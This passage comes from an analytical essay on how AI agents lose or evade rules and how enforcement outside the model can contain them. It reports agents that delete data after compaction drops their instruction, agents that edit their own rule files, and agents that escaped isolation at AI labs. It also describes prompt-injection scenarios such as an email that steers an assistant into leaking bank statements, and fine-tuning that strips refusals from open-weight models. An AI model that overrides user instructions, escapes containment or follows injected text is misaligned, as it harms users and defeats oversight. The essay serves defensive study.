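Chen forced the summaries to be short, which makes the results look worse. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived, but with a 15-word limit only 23% did. But Wang and colleagues used ordinary compaction prompts on much longer conversations, and on average only 17% of rules survived across the methods they tested. On one set of conversations, survival was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew. Labelling a rule as important helped, but with one combination of model and prompt it only raised survival from 9% to 22%.

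Compacting earlier may not solve the problem, because a long session then goes through more compactions. If each compaction had an independent 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Long conversations without compaction

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested for dilution in conversations that still fitted in the context window. Each of 12 models read a policy file with eight rules, then worked through a simulated server fault. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a detailed report, which a program checked against the rules. In some trials, Gamage also added descriptions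 of 20 cloud computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. An operator who checked only for the required items would have concluded that the model was following the policy.

The extra text seemed to matter more than the number of turns. In the two models that Gamage also tested with neutral padding of similar length, the meaning of the tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect.

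A ban on bullet points is a poor proxy for a ban on leaking passwords, though, because breaking it does no harm and bullet points come naturally in a long report. Gamage argues that the mechanism should be the same for any prohibition but hasn't tested that. Dilution also doesn't affect every model. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules at any length, and the agent in the inbox experiment followed its instruction until the conversation reached 100,000 tokens. On this evidence, compaction is a more serious danger than dilution to a rule like Yue's.

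### Rules in files the agent can edit

One way to keep a rule from disappearing is to store it in a memory file, a text file that the agent loads automatically at the start of every session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main memory file is CLAUDE.md. Anthropic explains that the copy in a project's top folder survives compaction because the harness rereads it from disk afterwards. OpenClaw can also re-insert parts of its instruction file after compaction, but users have to turn this on.

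A safety rule stored in an agent's memory file is exposed to the agent's own edits, and editing files is much of what such agents do. An agent that can write to the file can delete the rule while tidying up, or record a mistaken conclusion, such as that the user no longer wants to be asked. Unlike a mistake in a conversation, which usually ends with the session, a mistake in the memory file comes back in every later session. The rule is like a license check in a file the customer can change, except that the agent may change it by accident.

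Outsiders can also exploit the way harnesses gather context. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (September 2026), Li, Cui and colleagues reported that all 12 harnesses they tested could let low-trust content reappear in a more trusted role or persist longer than it should. Some makers have since released versions that reduce the problem.

Settings files need even more care, because they control what the harness permits. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a separate classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier's settings can't come from the project's folder, because a project could otherwise loosen the checks on itself. Until version 2.1.207, Claude Code accepted these settings from one file in that folder.

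### Where to keep "ask first"

The simplest remedy is to put the rule back into the context after each compaction. Chen's version saves the rule word for word outside the summary, which reduced violations to zero in the main test and used about 47 tokens. In a separate test, the models still completed 99% of the permitted tasks. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules into a list, which the harness then attached to the summary. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

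These improvements are large and cost very little. But the rule is still text that the model may or may not follow, as the 13 sessions with a repeated rule show. Someone also has to notice when a rule expires. "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying once the user approves the deletions, but it would keep blocking them if rules were only added to the list and never removed.

A different failure is that the agent edits its own rules. The operating system or the harness can prevent this by refusing writes to the file. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes special treatment for writes to protected paths in each of Claude Code's modes. The model can still disregard a rule that it can't edit, so protecting the file doesn't protect the inbox.

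The third option is to take the decision away from the model. Anthropic distinguishes instructions, which influence what Claude attempts, from permission rules, which Claude Code enforces whatever action the model attempts. An "ask" rule makes Claude Code prompt the user before a matching action, and a "deny" rule blocks the action. If the user only states a limit in conversation, the auto mode classifier will try to enforce it, but Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message. A separate checker doesn't help much if it gets its rules from the same conversation history as the model, since compaction can remove them.

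OpenClaw has a comparable feature for commands that run on the user's computer. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that the harness can hold a command until the user approves it, and that a denied command does not run. If a command needs approval and the harness can't reach anyone, the harness refuses it by default. Yue's agent issued commands of this kind, so an approval requirement would have held up the first deletion even though the model had lost the instruction. However, a May 2026 version of *Exec approvals* still described running without prompts as the default, though the July version no longer did.

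Approval also has drawbacks. If the harness asks about every command, a user sorting a large inbox will soon approve prompts without reading them. If the user permanently approves the mail program, that may cover deleting as well as searching. OpenClaw lets users restrict an approval to particular arguments, so they could allow searches and still be asked about deletions. According to OpenClaw, approvals reduce the risk of accidents but don't make files read-only, since an approved command can still change them.

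Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent can make without being able to delete anything. Replit's separation of the databases follows the same reasoning, since an agent that can't reach the live data can't change it, whether or not the code freeze instruction is still in its memory.

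## Safeguards inside models that users can download

Replit could cut its coding agent off from live data because it ran the system the agent worked in. A developer that lets people download a model gives up that kind of control. The download contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, write its system prompt and change the weights. Every safeguard in the download is therefore unprivileged, as with DRM, but some take much more work to remove than others.

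The owner of a downloaded model can simply leave out the system prompt that the developer recommends, along with any separate filters on the model's input and output. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for users to disable.

Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights. No single instruction decides whether the model refuses, so the owner can't remove refusals by changing one conditional branch. But the owner can train the model further until it stops refusing, or alter its internal state while it runs. The weights usually still contain the information the model was refusing to share.

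A developer can also remove material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. The owner then has no check to switch off, and can add the knowledge only through further training or in the model's input.

### What it takes to undo a refusal

In each step of further training, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights shift slightly towards the desired answers. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and other researchers showed that ten harmful examples could undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even harmless examples weakened its refusals. They used a service that let customers retrain a model hosted by OpenAI, so OpenAI could at least inspect the examples, but nobody inspects what an owner does to a downloaded model.

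Later studies found much the same. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps. The same is true of unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model.

OpenAI tested whether further training could remove the safeguards in its open model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability to answer difficult science questions.

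Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of retraining one themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. The labels don't prove that the removal worked, and many of these models are probably variants of the same few originals.

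### Training a model to resist retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed TAR, a method in which the developer simulates retraining attacks during safety training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. The method is meant to still allow harmless retraining. In one test, the researchers found that they could retrain protected models on economics without removing the protection against hazardous biological and chemical knowledge.

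*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two re-evaluations by other researchers in which TAR resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. More broadly, Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, because a step usually contains many examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples.

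Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, made the comparison more consistent. They tampered with 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, searching for the most effective settings each time. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude models that the tampering had broken, they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74.

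Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with added defences. One defence, TAR, reduced the worst score from 0.88 for the ordinary model to 0.76. But before tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After careful tuning, one defence reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, although it helped a Llama model much less. Such defences might therefore help a company adapt a model to its own documents without accidentally weakening the model's refusals.

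### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that had never learned a subject would be harder to misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data to remove knowledge related to biological threats. They measured that knowledge with questions that are harmless in themselves.

The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. In the strictest version, it removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as acceptable. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test and showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

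The researchers then retrained the models on biology texts of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a chosen subject.

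The filtered models still answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the input. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. They may be underestimating how much a model helps in finding material and putting it together. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at researching it.

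Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can learn a tendency from almost any part of it. A developer can't expect to make a model refuse reliably by removing bad examples from the data.

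The filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general capabilities and was trained without the same reduction. A model trained on half of the available material on a subject can still learn a lot about it.

### How much retraining restores the knowledge

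Three hundred million tokens may not be much of a barrier, since O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would cost about $50 for someone who already has suitable data. The data may be the larger obstacle. The research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

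This obstacle is much smaller where the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but not about others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose steeply with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better, but nobody has tested that.

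Work on text models has used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. That figure describes how little medicine the model learned, and restoring the knowledge takes far less than 7,000 times the effort. Bringing the filtered model back to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many tokens as doing the same for an unlearned model. When the researchers filtered whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, it took only 1.5 times as many.

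Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than leaving medicine out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an owner would need to bring the model back to the unfiltered level:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | With suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
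| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

The ratio rises quickly with model size, which is encouraging, and the largest model's general performance hardly changed, though it became somewhat worse at biology. But the absolute numbers are very small. It took 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to undo filtering alone, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training text.

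These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. One reason is that the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can get better at this by picking up vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions. The medical models were also smaller and had less knowledge to restore. Until researchers use the same measure on the same models, a claim that filtering withstands a given amount of retraining is hard to interpret without knowing how it was tested.

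### How far the comparison with DRM holds

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a developer can always open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The developer can publish a corrected model, but people who want the old one will keep it. Film companies were in a similar position with the Blu-ray discs they had already sold.

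Trained refusals also resemble DRM in that they only hinder access to what is already in the file, in this case the model's knowledge. One person can remove the refusals and publish the modified model, so other users don't have to remove them themselves.

The comparison with DVDs works less well for models trained on filtered data. A DVD contains the whole film, but such a model may never have learned the material that was removed. Someone would have to find that material and train the model on it, which requires some knowledge of the subject as well as of computing. This makes the safeguard harder to undo, but mainly for the first person to do it, because others can use the retrained model if that person publishes it.

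There is also a limit to how strong any of these safeguards can be. Because the owner can overwrite every number in the file, removing a safeguard never has to take more work than training a comparable model from scratch. Nobody has proved a result like the obfuscation theorem that shows how close to this limit a safeguard could get. In the results so far, removing safeguards has taken far less work than training a comparable model would.

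### The case for and against release

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. They argue that outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model and study its internal workings, which a hosted service rarely allows. Hossain and colleagues, for example, needed the weights to run their tests. Organisations can use an open model without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and developers can adapt one to languages that large AI companies neglect. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

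However, nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model or cut off those who abuse it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest language models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining these models takes expensive hardware and expertise.

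OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before release. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second question was whether release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

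Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time might. It still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the retrained gpt-oss. The researchers hadn't retrained those other models, so if anything the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added.

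OpenAI's approach was unusually thorough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that few developers test how dangerous an open model could become after malicious retraining. But when developers compare each release with existing open models, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single release seeming to matter. OpenAI's question about an absolute level guards against this, provided developers keep to that level when competitors don't.

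The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, based on data from 2025, so dangerous abilities that appear in closed models may soon appear in open ones. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits for open models because they can't add safeguards after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position and urges developers to build stronger safeguards into open models. It counts TAR and unlearning among the promising approaches, but both have done badly when outsiders tested them.

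Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. A developer could first give access to a limited group, or keep part of the model on its own servers, and watch for misuse before publishing all the weights. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model.

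## Enforcement outside the model

Whoever runs an agent also controls ordinary software outside the model. The harness, the operating system and the services the agent calls can refuse an action whatever the model outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security rules should be enforced in this software, without assuming that the model will behave well. A reference monitor checks each action the model requests against a policy and permits or rejects it. The trusted computing base includes the monitor, the policy, the operating system and whatever isolates the agent, but not the model.

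The model may be fooled as often as before, but the paper doesn't count a security violation if the monitor blocks the resulting action, whatever made the model request it. A rule in the monitor also can't disappear during compaction the way the instruction to Yue's agent apparently did.

### One hostile email

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and files and can send messages. The user asks it to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to a colleague, Dana. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank statements to an outside address, and the model follows it.

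Complete mediation, Anderson's first requirement, means that every request has to pass through the monitor. If the monitor checks outgoing email but the assistant can also create calendar invitations, the statements can leave in an invitation. Even displaying a message can send data out, because loading an image from the web sends a request to whoever hosts it. An attack on ChatGPT's Mac app leaked users' conversations this way.

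Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access it needs for the task, in this case one email and permission to write to Dana. The hidden text then can't affect the bank statements, because the assistant can't open them. But it is hard to know in advance what access an agent will need, because its job depends on what the user types next. A phone app's developer can list the permissions because the app does a fixed set of jobs.

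In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) enforce least privilege with fixed labels on every agent, tool and database. Their rules specify which sequences of calls the system allows, blocks or refers to the user. No attack succeeded in their benchmark tests, and the protected agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, they assume an agent oversteps only when hostile input prompts it to, so they trust the model more than *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does.

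Now suppose the user wants to send last month's statement to an accountant whose address is in the inbox. The assistant needs the statement, the inbox and permission to send, so limiting its access can't prevent a leak. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and tracks them as the data moves. One label restricts the statement to the user and the accountant, and another marks the address as coming from an email. The monitor can then block any attempt to send the statement to anyone else.

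Labels are fairly easy to track through an ordinary program, but a language model mixes everything in its context, so the only safe assumption is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. After the assistant has read a few dozen emails and files, everything it writes counts as both confidential and untrusted, and the labels no longer help the monitor decide anything. Researchers call this label explosion. One way to avoid it is to divide the work between two models and control what passes between them.

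### A planner that never reads the email

Willison proposed such a design, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name without receiving their contents.

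For the delivery date, the privileged model plans to fetch the supplier's email, have the quarantined model extract the date, and send the result to Dana. The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the bank statements. The text can still make that model return a wrong date or a hostile message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that a message drafted this way could carry further injections to the user's colleagues.

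The accountant's address is a bigger problem. The quarantined model has to find it, so hidden text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan then sends the statement to the attacker without any change to the steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw. Their system, CaMeL, deals with it as follows:

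1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything has fetched any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the tools and passes untrusted text to the quarantined model when the program requires it.
3. The interpreter tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter also keeps track of which values it derived from which others.
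4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

A policy might let the assistant send the statement to a known contact but require the user's approval for any other address. The labels stay useful because the interpreter combines most of the values itself and tracks exactly what it passes to the quarantined model.

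CaMeL guarantees that hostile text can't add a step to the program. The text can still change values and influence which planned branch the program takes, so security also depends on CaMeL's policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL with and without them. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

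Some requests don't fit the design. If a user asks the assistant to follow a file's instructions exactly, the file is both untrusted data and the user's instructions. In two trials without policies, the privileged model answered such a request by writing a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed systems fail on much the same few cases, and suggests that these cases mark a limit of information-flow control in general.

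### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents handle office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. An undefended agent completed 84%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent adjust its plan as it goes, completed 59.

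The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, because a weaker model writes worse programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on professional tasks that a team of agents shared. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Policies were off, so these figures don't include tasks that a policy would have blocked. The researchers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process results it never sees.

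CaMeL also uses more computing. Its designers report that the median task takes 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the usual output tokens.

The guarantee for a single agent doesn't extend to a team. When one agent delegates work to another, the second treats the message as its user's instructions, even if part of it came from a hostile web page. An average of 0.2% of attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo still succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately, all through this gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed it by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded after that, but the change lowered scores on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

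That zero is weak evidence by itself, because every attack in the same test also failed against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. The better argument for the design is that its protection doesn't depend on which attacks someone tries.

Planning everything in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a program that covered every situation it could foresee. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of the best undefended models. A fake button on a web page could still steer it onto the wrong branch. Policies do little to prevent this, because an instruction to click at a certain position doesn't show what the click will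 do.

### Letting a little information through

Some tasks are impossible if no information from untrusted text reaches the privileged model. An agent can't fix a reported bug, for example, without information from the report. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) lets the quarantined model pass on information, but only as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, because an attacker can't write an instruction in any of these forms.

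In their shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on both how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. For a bug report, the quarantined model returns the type of bug and the files and line numbers that look suspicious.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but keeps it short. An Explore Agent reads everything but cannot act. Before each step, it can send a hint to a Safe Agent, which takes the actions and never sees the untrusted text. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing. The limit on each hint was 100 characters for fixing bugs and 200 for AgentDojo. A detector also blocks hints that look like injections.

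The two papers report these results against fixed attacks:

| Design and task | Task success, undefended | Task success, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-directed, shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Type-directed, scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Type-directed, fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, fixing bugs | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
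| Twin Agent, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |

The CaMeL result comes from Hu and colleagues, who limited CaMeL to three attempts at writing a program instead of the usual ten. They give a figure of about 35% for ten attempts.

With type-directed separation, the zeros follow from the design, at least for text that only the quarantined model reads. The shopping agent's privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, so the design protects it from hostile reviewers but not from a hostile seller. Fake reviews could also raise a product's scores without containing any instructions, and Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee. Developers must also find a suitable set of fields for each task, which took considerable testing for the bug fixer.

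Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. It relies on short injections rarely working against strong models and on the detector catching most of those that might work. Hu and colleagues tested it with an attack that was adapted to the design and fully controlled what the Explore Agent sent. The Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded again. The original successes therefore seem to have been partly chance, and an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

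With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as the undefended agent. Its score on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains on other tasks made up for this in the overall score.

A common objection to all these designs is that the restrictions make agents less useful. The results suggest that the loss depends mostly on how much untrusted text determines the agent's next step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, because the user's request usually determines the steps. In debugging, each discovery changes the plan, and a developer currently has to choose between a design that provides a guarantee but completes a third fewer tasks and one that usually works but guarantees nothing.

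### Marking data inside the network

Other researchers have tried to build the separation into the model itself, with marks meant to be harder to lose or imitate than role labels. In 2024 Tong Wu and colleagues proposed segment embeddings, which add a vector to every token to show whether it came from the system, the user or outside data. In 2025 Egor Zverev and colleagues introduced ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token before the first layer.

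In both methods, software outside the model decides which tokens to mark, and an attacker who controls only the text can't remove the marks. Both groups reported that their models were better at separating instructions from data and at resisting injections.

However, the model still has to learn what the marks mean, and nothing in these networks stops a marked instruction from influencing the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. Nobody has proved this, but the adaptive attacks on trained defences are consistent with it.

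Perfect separation might not be desirable, because agents often have to follow instructions they find during a task, such as the documentation for a tool. The harder problem is deciding which of these instructions to follow and how much authority to give them.

### Guards that are models

A developer can also have a second model check what the agent reads or is about to do. The agent can't rewrite this guard, but the guard usually reads the same hostile text, so an attacker can try to fool both. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack let 28.0% through once the attacks adapted, while some system-level designs held up.

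A learned guard also falls short of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. It is too large to analyse completely, and there is no exact statement of what it should allow, so nobody can verify that it does its job. It may still be worth having, since it stops many ordinary attacks and requires few resources.

Exact policies outside the model cannot enforce every rule. They can specify which addresses may receive bank statements, but no policy language has a general definition of "harmful" or "sensitive", because both depend on context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts this objection and treats translating ordinary language into exact rules as an open problem. A language model can draft the rules, but nobody can yet guarantee that the draft matches what the user meant.

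It makes sense to use exact rules wherever someone can write them and leave the rest to learned guards. If a guard then misclassifies an email, the rule about bank statements still applies. Claude Code combines the two, with permission rules, a classifier and an optional operating-system sandbox.

### Separating proposal from approval

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a program, such as which folders it can change and whether it can use the network. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much a sandbox adds to other checks on an agent's commands. The design borrows the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. A planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries it out if the gate approves it, and an auditor reviews the records. The whole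 layer consists of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, which a person could read in a day or two, although it also depends on the operating system.

Jing tested it on 117 dangerous commands written so as to get past the rules:

| Configuration | Commands that succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of the command | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
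| Full design with a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The last two configurations differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It probably helps because the gate checks how a command is written, and the same command can be written in many ways, while the operating system controls access to the file that the command actually tries to change.

The 7.7% is less reliable than it looks because it comes from Jing's model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran a set of these commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect, but individual results often differed from the model's predictions, so the close match between the two rates is partly luck. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one escaped the sandbox by deleting a file on a different drive.

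A direct comparison gives firmer evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Of these, 45 were refused with the sandbox on but executed with it off, and none showed the reverse.

The full design wrongly refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). Jing attributes this to the gate and the sandbox allowing different folders, which a developer could presumably fix.

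For comparison, Jing told three hosted models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action and asked them to judge a sample of the same commands. They let through 94.7% of the disguised ones. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. Both the models and the gate would do better if an attentive person gave the approvals.

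### Approvals that nobody reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, however, that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful users can miss data hidden in a message if it doesn't show on the screen. According to Willison, CaMeL's designers list user fatigue among its limitations.

The best answer is to ask the user for approval less often. An agent in a sandbox can work freely in its own folder, and the user needs to approve only actions that reach outside it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Information-flow labels can also reduce prompts. With them, the assistant could send Dana the delivery date without asking, and interrupt the user only when it is about to send a bank statement to an address it found in an email.

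The approval also has to apply to the file that runs. In an early version of Jing's system, someone could change a file after the gate had approved it, and the executor would run the changed version. Jing now ties each approval to the file's exact contents and makes it valid for only one use. Tests revealed this flaw and three others, all of which Jing had missed when reviewing the design.

### Answers with no action to block

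If someone asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, the harm is in the answer, so a monitor that checks actions has no action to block. The same is true of a summary that hostile text has made misleading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers only agents' actions and offers no remedy for false or deceptive answers. A provider can check an answer before showing it to the user, but that check has to judge what the text means, so it will usually be another learned guard.

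Enforcement outside the model is therefore much more useful for an agent with access to email than for a chatbot that only answers questions. It can still help with a chatbot when displaying the text causes an action, such as loading an image. The program that shows the answer can refuse to load images from unknown sites without understanding the answer.

### Containing more capable models

Another objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will escape any confinement. In 2026, isolation failed during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, and agents compromised systems at both Hugging Face and OpenAI without an outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the principles were sound but the implementation was incomplete, because the restrictions didn't cover shared services and indirect routes.

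This reply is reasonable, but it could be given after almost any escape, since someone can usually identify the unchecked route afterwards. To prevent escapes, developers need to find these routes first, which the paper acknowledges is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Anderson thought such components were too big to verify.

External rules are safer to repair than a model. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission can't allow anything the monitor blocked before, whereas retraining a model can make it better at resisting one kind of attack and worse at another. But a monitor in ordinary software is still only as trustworthy as the person who administers the machine.

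## Hardware-protected enforcement

The administrator of a machine can replace every program on it, but usually can't read a key the manufacturer has built into the processor. The processor uses the key to sign or decrypt data and never outputs the key itself. A remote party who trusts the manufacturer can therefore recognise a genuine chip, and the administrator can't imitate one in software.

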